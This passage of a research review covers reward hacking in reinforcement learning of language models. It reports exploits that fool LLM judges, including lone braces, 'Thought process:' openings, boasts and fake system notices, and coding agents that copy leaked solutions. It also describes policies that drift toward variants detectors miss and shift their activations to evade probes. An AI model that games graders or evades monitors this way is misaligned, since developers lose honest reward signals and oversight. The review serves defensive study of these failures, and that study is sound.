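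The main experiment had 36 runs. Four judges each graded runs on hard and easy problems, three more graded runs on hard problems only, and three control runs started without planted exploits. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. An exploit family counted as having taken hold when the share of wrong but accepted answers from that family stayed at least 5 percentage points above its starting level for two tests in a row.

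In all 12 runs where a family took hold, the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. That family had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, the highest propensity in only 2, and neither in 5. The researchers then did six more runs, each with only two planted families, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, the policy wrote one family more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The family with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs.

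The false-positive rate alone is still a good predictor of whether a family takes hold. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranks a random case in which a family took hold above a random case in which one did not 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. Exposure improves most on the false-positive rate for exploits that the judge readily accepts but the policy seldom writes.

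Exposure also predicts when the first family takes hold. In the main runs, this happened at about step 281 / exposure^1.03, which is step 91 for an exposure of 3 and step 44 for an exposure of 6. By then, the families had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded outputs. A random audit of 2% of outputs would check about 5 to 16 of these. Even with 234 rewarded outputs, the chance that the expert sees none of them is below 1%, so sparse audits would very probably reveal the exploit before it took hold. Suppressing it is harder, because a penalty of −1 hardly matters at this audit rate. A developer who recognizes the exploit in the first few audits may do better to repair the judge.

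All the exploits took hold on hard problems, but on easy ones, even families with exposures as high as 9.4 stayed rare. In the first ten steps, the more vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of outputs on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. An exploit becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other outputs in its group, which is harder on easy problems because many honest answers are right.

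### Rejecting one family by rule

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs, using a pattern detector to reject one family of exploits. They chose runs in which exposure and false-positive rate gave different predictions for which family would come next. They kept the same judge, random seed and recipe for the starting policy, and recorded their predictions before training.

In two of the runs, the rule rejected the family that the judge accepted most often, and the family that had taken hold in the original run did so again. Fixing the worst error found in testing the judge therefore did not change which exploit spread, because the policy was collecting more rewards from a different exploit.

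In the other two runs, the rule rejected the original winner. With the judge R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the family with the next-highest exposure replaced it. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the prediction failed. Fake system notices had the highest remaining exposure, but the judge accepted only 30% of them, compared with 26% of the starting policy's outputs overall, so they had almost no advantage and stayed rare. Instead, boasts such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct" became common, though they had ranked third by exposure. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in all four runs.

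When the rule rejected the original winner, the delays of 10 and 20 steps described in the first section lasted only one or two tests. The policy was already writing other exploits that the judge accepted, so it didn't have to discover new ones. The rule also raised those exploits' advantages, as the audit did in the group of eight.

The timing gives a rough check on whether the penalty transferred to the other families. A rejected answer scored the same as an honest failure, so training pushed the rejected family down in every group where the judge accepted something else. If this had also made the other families much rarer, they should have taken hold later than predicted from their exposure. In the three runs where the prediction was correct, the winner took hold at steps 60, 80 and 50, compared with predicted steps of 55, 61 and 66. If the rule had halved the other families' exposure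 from the start, the same formula would have predicted steps 112, 125 and 135.

A large and immediate transfer therefore seems unlikely in these runs, but a smaller or slower one could have gone unnoticed because the 90% prediction windows ran from around step 30 to beyond step 100. In two of these three runs, the policy also produced the rejected family less often than the eventual winner, so there were fewer rejections whose effect could spread. The four runs do show drift after complete rejection of one exploit.

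### How a later exploit overtakes the first

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it is of little use for predicting what happens after the first takeover. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second family took hold later, and in all six the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three runs with two planted families, the second had a starting exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46, whereas no family in the main runs had taken hold with an exposure below 1.92.

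The comparison within each group explains this. At the start, the judge Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted about 22% of the policy's outputs. Once the policy wrote mostly braces, the average reward in a group approached 69%, the rate at which the judge accepted braces. The table shows each output's average advantage at both stages, not divided by the standard deviation.

| Output | Average reward | Advantage at the start | Advantage once braces fill the groups |
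|---|---|---|---|
| Lone brace | 0.69 | +0.47 | 0 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.86 | +0.64 | +0.17 |
| Honest attempt | about 0.22 | about 0 | −0.47 |

At first, both exploits gain ground on honest attempts, and the brace spreads faster because the policy writes it more often. Once braces fill the groups, they no longer gain from the comparison, but the opening phrase still does. Honest attempts lose ground because most fail on hard problems, so nothing pushes the policy back toward them.

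The second family can overtake the first only if the policy still writes it occasionally. In one run, the judge accepted 61% of boasts and 90% of empty claims such as "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems". But the policy had stopped writing the empty claims by the time the boasts took over, and the boasts stayed dominant. Chance also affects the timing. In two runs with the same judge and almost the same starting rates of braces and opening phrases, the phrase took hold 10 steps after the brace in one and 130 steps after in the other.

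Auditing the dominant exploit could make another exploit more likely to overtake it. If penalties lower the average reward of a brace from 0.69 to 0.40, the average reward in groups full of braces falls to the same level, and the advantage of an unaudited opening phrase rises from 0.17 to 0.46. To keep the phrase from overtaking the brace, the penalties would also have to make the phrase rarer, through the policy's shared parameters, by enough to outweigh this gain. Lyu and colleagues ran no sparse audits, so this is a prediction from the formula. It suggests that an experiment on transfer should continue well past the first change of exploit and record how often the policy still writes the unaudited variants.

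### Do the 14 families share a flaw?

These takeovers count as moves between variants only if the families exploit the same flaw. The 14 families include symbols, random characters, opening phrases, the single word "True", verdicts wrapped in web-page code, commands to the judge and claims of correctness in other languages. None of them gives an answer or any mathematical work. A judge that first checked for either would stop rewarding all 14, so by the repair test they are variants of the same exploit.

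The detectors that Lyu and colleagues used to count exploits already contain such a check. They never assign an output to an exploit family if the output contains a boxed answer or real mathematical work, and they flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. They would need a change before they could serve as a repair, because they define real work as at least three digits or two mathematical expressions, so a correct answer that consists only of "12" would fail. The researchers used the detectors to reject single families and did not test a general check for content during training.

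The judges' acceptance rates complicate this classification. The table shows how often six judges accepted two of the strings on the same 471 problems.

| Judge | Lone brace | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
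| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

The last two judges are recent models that received the same prompt and settings. Qwen3.6 accepted the brace on most problems but rejected nearly everything else. It accepted the fake system notice, for example, on only 0.6% of problems. A judge that failed to look for mathematics should have accepted other empty answers too, so this one probably has a narrower flaw that involves braces. If a rule rejected the brace, the policy could earn almost no reward from the other strings tested. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, by contrast, several families still earned reward after the rule had removed one.

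Qwen3.8 accepted only two of the strings, "Thought process:" and, on 0.4% of problems, "True". Even with the highest propensity the researchers had measured for these families on hard problems, exposure would have been below 0.17, so they did not train a policy against this judge. Its low acceptance rates are encouraging, but they were measured only on fixed strings.

A judge can also become easier to exploit as it gets better at grading ordinary answers. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, graded ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9% compared with 93.3%, averaged over right and wrong answers), but it accepted braces and opening phrases far more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Both judges graded the same three starting policies, so the difference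 comes from what the judges accept. A developer who replaces a judge to close one exploit therefore needs to test the new judge on other exploits.

### A hundred rounds of patches

The patching cycle of Liu and colleagues changed the reward after every round in which the policy found a new loophole, whereas the runs with a rejection rule changed it once. The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, read the rules of a simulated institution, the scoring criteria and all the patches so far, then wrote six strategies. A second language model worked out what each strategy would do under the rules and scored the result.

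The policy could therefore avoid a patch just by reading it, whereas a policy under audit learns about a penalty only through training. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave an untrained copy of the model the same growing list of patches and the same number of attempts on the 32 institutions with a documented history. Its strategies matched 42.8% of the amendments that real authorities had later made, compared with 61.3% when training updated the model. Training therefore helped the policy find loopholes that it did not find by reading alone.

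The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of these institutions.

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Round with the best score | Strategies that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
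| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

Loopholes kept accumulating, but patching one version at a time made the exploits less rewarding and harder to recognize. Scores peaked early in most of the institutions, and in the last round only one strategy in six passed in the airline simulation and none passed in the others. Later strategies that kept an old mechanism under new wording often earned low scores.

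The drug-patent simulation also has a sequence of loopholes that need different repairs. The first patch limited how often a drug company could use a patent dispute to delay a cheaper competitor by 30 months, as Congress did in 2003. Later patches restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Others addressed practices such as moving patients to a slightly changed product, for which US lawmakers have so far only proposed limits. All of these tactics keep cheaper drugs off the market, but a rule against one leaves the others available, so they are different exploits by the repair test. A penalty on one could transfer to another only if the policy had learned something about their shared purpose.

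The researchers measured how hard each loophole was to close by asking a language model for the smallest number of independent patches that would close it. They compared reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search, which combines and alters high-scoring strategies without training the model. Loopholes from the two methods needed about the same number of patches on average. The researchers then pooled the strategies from all their methods and closed the most common surviving loophole in each of five rounds. Strategies from reinforcement learning survived much longer. Many of the evolutionary strategies had looked independent but failed within a few rounds, because a patch for one also blocked others.

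That second test is useful because it shows directly which strategies share a weakness. If one patch blocks ten strategies that look different, the developer has closed only one flaw. But the same language model decided which strategies survived, and the strategies didn't change during the five rounds. A policy in training could have rewritten them to fit the new patches, as the policies in the longer runs did.

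Heavier penalties did not stop the policy from searching for loopholes either. The scoring rules deducted points for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, and Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by up to 20. The first loophole appeared later, but the policy still found most of the historical ones. In three of the institutions, Liu and colleagues also penalized the policy for moving away from its starting point. It matched 67% to 73% of the amendments, depending on the strength of that penalty, and 70% without it. Unlike audit penalties, which target the exploit itself, the deductions punished bad outcomes, which a loophole can avoid by design. The result suggests caution about relying on general deterrence when an undetected exploit is still rewarded.

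### Repairing the training environment

Developers of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands, often try to remove the flaw instead of penalizing its use. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that copied finished solutions left in their working environment. In one early run, the model did this in 12.33% of its attempts to build a new software feature and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. It found solutions in old builds, packaged copies of the program and caches. On bug-fixing tasks, models also retrieved the official fix from the project's recorded history. The researchers deleted the leaked copies they found and protected the test files from changes.

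Once a leaked file is gone, no policy can copy it, however strongly earlier training favoured doing so, but another copy may remain elsewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model developed by Xiaomi, describes early experiments in which agents that had to repair a bug installed a newer version of the software, downloaded the corrected file, copied the current project, read a discussion of the original fix or searched for later releases. All of these actions need internet access, so cutting the connection should stop them together, which makes them variants of one exploit by the repair test. Solutions left in local build logs, caches and project history each need a separate cleanup.

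The developers then gave another agent examples of known exploits and had it search the cleaned environments for more. It found many that had never appeared during training. The developers closed these and reran the agent, repeating the process until it could no longer exploit any of the environments. Because no policy was being trained during this search, it shows how many exploits remained available, not which ones a penalized policy would have adopted. A search before training can remove exploits that the policy has not yet been rewarded for using.

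The developers of MiMo-V2.6 continued to audit agents during training, since the changing policy might find shortcuts that the search had missed. They gave attempts confirmed as exploits zero reward and recalculated the advantages in their groups. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of repairs and penalties. Beam's developers moved grading into a separate environment, removed later project history, and had a model examine passing submissions and give detected exploits no reward. This makes sense as a defence, but if exploits become rarer, we cannot tell whether the repairs or the penalties were responsible. Separating their effects would require a run with only the repairs, and counts of each kind of exploit in both runs.

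Blocking one route can prevent a policy from learning an exploit without removing its tendency to try. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the environment intercepted commands that agents used to look up finished fixes and returned a warning during both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When the researchers later allowed the commands, performance fell slightly. They attribute this to lack of practice, since the model's attempts to use the commands succeeded less often than ordinary problem-solving. The exploit brought no immediate benefit, but further training with the commands unblocked could have taught the policy to use them well.

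Zhang and colleagues also describe an exploit that returned after two attempted repairs. Their policy performed office tasks by calling software tools, and a language model helped grade the results. The grading was too lenient toward malformed calls, which the software refused to run. One attempt earned full reward even though the software rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 office attempts used in the update contained rejected calls, and rewards collapsed. The researchers tightened the grading so that only successful calls counted toward completing a task. They restarted training from an earlier checkpoint three times, keeping each repair when they added the next.

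| Restarted from | Repair added | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each malformed call, with a minimum reward of zero | Performance deteriorated again at step 146 |
| Step 130 | Halve the response length and cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 | Rewards collapsed again at step 187 |
| Step 170 | End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call | Training stayed stable to step 270 |

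The deduction left some reward for attempts with a few malformed calls, and the shorter limits only reduced how many calls an attempt could contain. The last repair removed the reward from every attempt with even one malformed call. Training then remained stable for 100 steps, longer than the 76 and 57 steps before the earlier relapses. That fits the idea that a complete repair succeeds where partial ones fail. But this was a single sequence of runs, and the last restart had all the repairs in place. The relapses were also returns to the same exploit, so the runs provide no evidence about movement to a variant.

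*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a repair to a judge that graded factual answers. One policy learned to add headings, bullet points and invented background sections. At the end of training, the judge, GPT-4o, accepted 31.3% of its answers to a set of held-out questions, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. When Su reformatted other models' answers in a similar style without changing their content, their scores rose by 7 to 17 points in most tests, so the judge was generally biased toward such formatting. Su then replaced the judge's long grading instructions with a five-line prompt to check only whether the answer has the same meaning as the reference, and saw no further reward hacking in many later runs.

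The new prompt may have removed the flaw, but only 1 of the 16 original runs had developed the exploit. If each later run still had a 1 in 16 chance of developing it, 16 runs would all avoid it 36% of the time. Repeating the affected run several times with each prompt would be a stronger test. The new judge also scores both training and evaluation, so an exploit that fools it would raise both scores. Only a separate check of the answers, like the comparison with the references that exposed the first exploit, would show that the policy had found a new one.

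## Experiments with penalties from a learned detector or a retrained judge

A developer can repair a judge only after working out what is wrong with it. The developer can instead train a model on known bad outputs and use it to score every output, including kinds that no expert has checked. This model can be a separate detector that triggers a penalty, or the judge itself after retraining. In both cases, an unaudited variant loses its reward only if the model recognizes it. Most such models do well on a fixed test set, but far fewer remain accurate once a policy trains against them and can find the outputs they miss.

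### Detectors that looked accurate before training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* has the most thorough tests of detectors as a source of penalties. It also introduced the LeetCode environment used by Li and colleagues. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments, using ten random seeds for each condition. In the coding environment, the policy can pass by defining its own test function. In the medical environment, it gets half the usual reward for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's mistaken suggestion. In the third, it writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to the number of factual claims, so inventing facts raises the reward.

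The researchers built two detectors for the coding environment. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, fitted to existing datasets about deception and flattery that contained no exploits from the environment. The other was a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, prompted with a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. They used examples from the environment to choose this prompt and to set the score at which the model flagged an output. A flagged output lost 3 points, which is also the reward for passing the tests. A caught exploit therefore earned 0.5, the same as an honest program that runs but gives wrong results.

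Most runs still ended with more exploits than correct programs. Policies trained against the language model ended only slightly better at programming than they started, and those trained against the probe ended slightly worse.

The policy drifted from variants of the exploit that the detector tended to catch toward variants that it tended to miss. The language model missed exploits slightly more often when explanatory text accompanied them, and the share of exploits with an explanation after the code was 5% in runs without a detector and 29% in runs with one. Comments acknowledging that the code was broken made detection more likely, and the share of exploits with such comments fell from 42% to 6%. Protecting the test function would end the reward for all these programs, so they are variants of the same exploit by the repair test.

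This is the clearest published sign of drift between variants under a penalty, though the figures are shares of exploits, not of all outputs. The features the researchers identified also explain little of the evasion. The correlation between correct detection and the presence of an explanation after the code was only −0.03.

The policies evaded the probe in two stages. They first wrote exploits that the probe would have missed from the start. Once exploits dominated, the policies' activations also changed, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues measured this change in activations by running each output through both the trained and the original model and comparing the probe's scores. The change was concentrated in the layer that the probe read and a nearby one. A detector that reads only the text cannot fail in this second way, because its input does not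 depend on the policy's activations.

### Why random errors do less harm

To find out whether the detectors failed because of the number of errors they made or the kind, the researchers simulated detectors with random errors. They reversed each output's true label with a fixed probability, which gave detectors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. A policy cannot learn to evade these detectors, because their errors don't depend on what an output contains.

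The simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed exploits at least as well as the two trained detectors, a probe and a language model. Policies trained with the simulated detectors also learned at least as much programming. On a test set from the environment, the probe was 76% accurate and the language model 86%. The simulated detector with 70% accuracy is the more informative comparison because it was less accurate than both.

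The average rewards make this result more striking. Wong and colleagues calculated them for the 90% detector, assuming that an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time. The table extends their calculation to the other detectors, using the error rates measured before training.

| Detector | Exploits caught | Honest outputs flagged | Average reward for an exploit | Average reward for an honest attempt |
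|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Language model | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

Before training, exploits yielded about the same reward as honest attempts under the language model, but more than twice as much as honest attempts under the simulated 70% detector. If these ratios had stayed constant, the language model should have deterred exploits better. But its accuracy fell during training, while the simulated detector's accuracy was fixed. The probe detected so few exploits that they yielded more reward than honest attempts from the beginning, even without evasion.

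The running example shows how systematic errors can make a penalty ineffective. Suppose two thirds of the exploits are bare symbols, one third are opening phrases, and a detector catches two thirds of all exploits. A caught exploit gets a reward of 0 and a missed one gets 1. If the misses are random, symbols and phrases both average 1/3, so the policy gains nothing by switching between them. If the detector instead catches every symbol and no phrases, symbols get 0 and phrases get 1. The policy can then keep its full reward by writing only phrases, which lowers the share of exploits caught from two thirds to zero without any change in the detector.

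*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated grading. In one of them, Egashira and colleagues programmed a checker for arithmetic tasks to accept any answer that contained a particular word. The policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. In another study, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and a policy still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. However, a different model collapsed with random errors in only 30% of its rewards.

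A second detector is a weak safeguard if it misses the same variants as the first, and detectors' errors are often correlated. Wong and colleagues took outputs from three runs trained against Qwen3-235B and scored them with three other language models that had played no part in training. Qwen3-235B's accuracy had dropped by 43% over training, and the accuracy of the other three had dropped by 30–34%. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading language-model judges carry only about as much information as two independent ones.

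### A probe fitted to exploits from three runs

The probe and the language model had to recognize exploits without having seen the loophole in use. Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe to the exploit itself. They collected outputs on 704 problems from three policies that had learned to exploit the coding environment without any penalty, and added outputs from the original model. On test outputs from the same sources, the new probe classified 93.5% correctly and caught 92% of exploits.

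They then repeated the three training runs with penalties from this probe. They also trained seven policies with new random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. The probe suppressed exploits in both sets of runs, and exploits never took over in the three repeated runs.

In the new runs, training shifted the policies' activations enough to lower the probe's scores for the same text by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not lower the scores in the repeated runs. The original probe, which most policies had evaded, had a corresponding drop of 0.24. The policies in the new runs were therefore learning to avoid detection even though few exploits appeared. A low exploit rate does not show that a detector still works, and a policy whose activations have shifted this far might later exploit the judge without triggering penalties.

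This experiment is a fairly mild test of unseen variants. The new runs used the same model, loophole and type of problem, and the problems used to fit the probe overlapped with those used in training. Across the coding runs, policies wrote several kinds of fake test, all variants of the same exploit. Some checked nothing, some checked only a few easy cases, and some printed results without checking them. The researchers could have tested transfer between variants by fitting the probe to some of them and leaving out the others, but they divided their data by training run.

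The result also depends on the probe reading the policy's own activations. Repeating a run with the same seed seems to have kept these activations close to the ones the researchers used to fit the probe. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that developers can seldom afford to train a large model several times just to fit a detector for one more run.

### Stronger penalties and more evasion

A weak penalty may fail to stop exploits, while a strong one gives the policy more to gain from evading the detector. Wong and colleagues measured the penalty's relative size by dividing its average in the first 20 steps by the average of the other rewards. When penalties were relatively large, fewer runs ended in exploits (a correlation of −0.65). Activations also tended to shift more in a way that lowered the probe's scores, but this correlation was weaker (−0.24).

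Penalties at half the usual size did not suppress the exploit at all, and the policies adopted it without first learning to evade the detector. The researchers also tried doubling the usual size and making the penalty proportional to the probe's score, so almost every output lost some reward. In 40% of these runs, the exploit disappeared, but the policy also stopped solving problems and wrote useless programs that the probe scored as harmless.

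A gentler option is to drop flagged outputs from the update, so that they are neither rewarded nor penalized. With the probe, this prevented the shift in activations, but the policy still exploited the judge with outputs that the probe had missed from the start.

Dropping exploits from the update can fail even with a perfect detector. Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every exploit, and exploits still took over in 4 of 10 runs. The update included programs that defined their own tests but also solved the problem. These programs kept their full reward, which reinforced the habit of writing tests, as in the runs by Li and colleagues that treated caught exploits as ordinary failures.

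In the medical and biography environments, the researchers lowered the alarm threshold, replaced the hardest tasks with easier ones, and either dropped the outputs flagged by the probe or used a more capable language model as the detector. The table shows how much the exploit rate changed compared with training without a detector.

| Environment | Detector | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|---|
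| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice | Language model | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Language model | No reduction | −86.2 points |

The easier tasks account for part of the improvement. In the coding environment, they reduced the share of runs that ended in exploits from 100% to 60% without any detector. In the biography runs with the language model, the lower threshold and the more capable model mattered most.

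The biography probe failed because the exploits changed. It detected 68% of exploits on a test set, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the exploit spread during training. The improved language model suppressed the exploit, but the policy learned the task less well than it could have, with the reference text supporting only 32% of the claims in its biographies, compared with 49% when the researchers trained without the double weight on detail and without a detector.

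### Retraining the judge on bad answers

Retraining the judge removes the need for a separate penalty, because an exploit that the judge rejects earns no reward. Zhao and colleagues drew the 20,000 rejected sentences they added to a judge's training data from a narrow source. They asked GPT-4o-mini to solve problems step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually introduces the work without doing any. They then tested the judge on ten strings that were not among these sentences, including a blank space, punctuation marks and the word "Solution" in several languages.

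Two comparison judges help separate the effect of the added sentences from that of ordinary training. One is the original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other was trained on the same 160,000 graded answers as the new judge, but without the added sentences. The table shows false-positive rates for the ten strings on five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average rate | Highest rate for any string |
|---|---|---|
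| Original model | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on graded answers and opening sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came before the researchers added any bad openings, although the original model also used a different prompt. The added openings mattered mainly on general reasoning questions, where they reduced the false-positive rate from 11.5% to 0.1% for a blank space and from 10.9% to 2.0% for "Thought process:". Examples of one variant thus lowered the reward for others that look nothing like it, which is the kind of generalization a learned correction needs. The judge's agreement with human graders barely changed, so it had not simply become stricter overall.

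A policy would be unlikely to exploit the remaining errors by chance. Suppose it wrote a lone colon in 4% of its outputs, and the judge accepted it 2.9% of the time. With 256 outputs per step, the exposure would be about 0.3, well below 1.92, the lowest value at which an exploit took hold in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. But the same training data can generalize differently in different models. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the same data accepted the ten strings on an average of 3.6% of general reasoning questions, compared with 0.7% for the smaller judge. Zhao and colleagues left open whether the judge would resist misleading phrases at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the work.

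A policy in training can try more than ten strings, and judges that do well on fixed tests have failed when a policy was trained against them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Huang and colleagues that used fine-tuned judges as the source of reward. With a judge that writes out its verdict, the policy's reward began to diverge from its true accuracy at around step 450. A judge that only outputs a score did not have this problem. Fixed tests had shown the same contrast, with simple patterns fooling judges that write out their verdicts, fine-tuned or not, in up to 77.9% of cases. This suggests that the form of a judge may matter as much as its training data. However, the comparison did not test the effect of adding exploits to the training data, so we cannot infer from it how the judge built by Zhao and colleagues would perform when used to train a policy.

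*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong judge that grade answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76–82% of verdicts and the strong one on 92%. Policies exploited the strong judge less, but throughout training it still credited them with meeting criteria that the panel judged unmet. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that adding a general style check to a judge, without retraining it, ended an exploit that had overwhelmed it.

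### A detector trained against an adversary

A developer can search for a detector's weaknesses before a policy does. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* by training two models against each other. The judge is a reward model, which scores each output based on human preferences. A policy called the Hacker learns to write outputs that score highly but that a detector called the Auditor doesn't flag, while the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest outputs.

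The Auditor uses responses that people preferred as its examples of honest work, and involves no audits by experts. To find exploits, the researchers select outputs from the Hacker that score higher than the preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction, as measured in the reward model's internal activations. The researchers don't have to label exploits, but this method could miss an exploit whose activations resemble those of preferred responses.

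The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy. They multiply each output's reward by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the output is honest and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test of high-scoring outputs, A averaged 0.89 for honest ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an output at the honest average keeps 79% of its reward, and one at the exploit average keeps 4%. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations, not the policy's, so the policy can change A only by changing its text. This rules out the shift in activations that undermined the probes.

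Beigi and colleagues tested flattery, excessive length and cheating on programming tests. They also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs, which allows a comparison between a detector and a retrained judge. With Llama-3.1-8B, cheating on programming tests made up 56.9% of outputs after ordinary training, 32.3% with the retrained reward model and 18.4% with the Auditor. The policy trained with the Auditor also solved slightly more problems. The researchers say the Auditor did better because it acts throughout training, while retraining is a one-time fix. But the retrained reward model and the Auditor both stayed fixed while the policy trained, so the gap must have another cause, such as what each model learned or how sharply it cut the reward.

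The most relevant experiment fits the Auditor to one kind of exploit, then uses it while training policies that could learn another. This tests whether the detector generalizes to held-out exploits while a policy optimizes against it. The table also includes figures from the paper's main results for training with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. All these results appear to be for Llama-2-7B, judging by the starting rates.

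| Auditor fitted to | Flattery rate | Average length in tokens | Rate of cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| No Auditor, KL penalty | 57.6% | 271 | 47.9% |
| Flattery | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Cheating on tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Fitting the Auditor to flattery almost halved the length of responses, and fitting it to length greatly reduced flattery. Both effects are much larger than those of the KL penalty. Flattery and length exploit different flaws according to the repair test, so the correction generalized beyond variants of a single exploit. This is the best evidence that a learned correction can suppress exploits missing from its training data.

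The evidence is much weaker for cheating on tests. Auditors fitted to flattery or length did no better against it than the KL penalty did. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a random honest output above a random exploit, was only 0.55–0.62 for transfer involving programming, where 0.5 is chance level. Even an Auditor at chance level can reduce exploits by shrinking all rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the weight of the KL penalty, so the policy moves less in any direction. A control run that scales every reward down by the same factor would show how much of the apparent transfer comes from smaller rewards.

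Some of the reported accuracy figures are also inconsistent. For cheating on tests, the paper gives error rates of 5.6% on honest outputs and 5.2% on exploits, which imply an AUC of at least 0.89, but the reported AUC is 0.84. The error rates and the AUC can both be correct only if they come from different test sets. The measured exploit rates are more useful here because they come from the policies' behaviour, not the Auditor's scores.

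The Hacker also provides some evidence about the policy's shared parameters. When it trained only on programming, its flattery rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, though flattery had earned it no reward. Training it on flattery raised its rate of cheating on tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Rewarding one exploit can therefore encourage another. Penalizing one may not discourage the other by a similar amount, because the second exploit normally continues to earn rewards.

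### When the policy shapes the retraining data

Retraining a detector regularly might let it keep up with the policy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verification methods for robots, explains that training against a verifier moves the policy toward outputs that the verifier gets wrong, so a single correction no longer holds after the next round of training. But with regular retraining, the policy's outputs determine what the detector learns.

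Even ordinary progress in language models makes judges less accurate. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose the correct one of two mathematics answers from older models, then tested them on answers from newer models. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of judge and training method. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. None of the newer models had been trained against these judges, so a policy rewarded for the judge's mistakes could cause a larger drop.

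Retraining only on recent outputs can make a detector forget older exploits. If penalties have almost eliminated bare symbols, recent audits will contain hardly any, and a detector retrained on those audits may stop recognizing symbols, which would then earn rewards again. Beigi and colleagues guard against this by storing up to 1,000 of the Hacker's earlier outputs. When they stored only 250, the final rate of cheating on tests was 25.0% instead of 18.4%. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, judges trained only on newer answers were up to 3.3 points less accurate on older answers than judges trained on the older ones, though a few were more accurate. Training on older answers and then newer ones gave a better balance.

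Sparse audits also limit how fast a detector can adapt. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, an opening phrase took hold only 10 steps after a brace did. An expert who checks 2% of 256 outputs per step would give about 51 verdicts in that time, and only some would concern the new exploit.

The developer must also decide how to label unaudited outputs in the retraining data. If the developer labels them as honest and the audit rate is 2%, the data will contain about 49 opening phrases labelled as honest for every one labelled as an exploit. The retrained detector would then learn to approve these phrases because the policy wrote them often. Using only audited outputs avoids these false labels.

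Random audits could also correct the detector's mistakes directly, through the audit term in the doubly robust reward. But none of these experiments combined a detector with random audits, so we don't know whether the added noise would outweigh the detector's benefit.

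## Choosing audits that reach unseen variants, and testing whether they do

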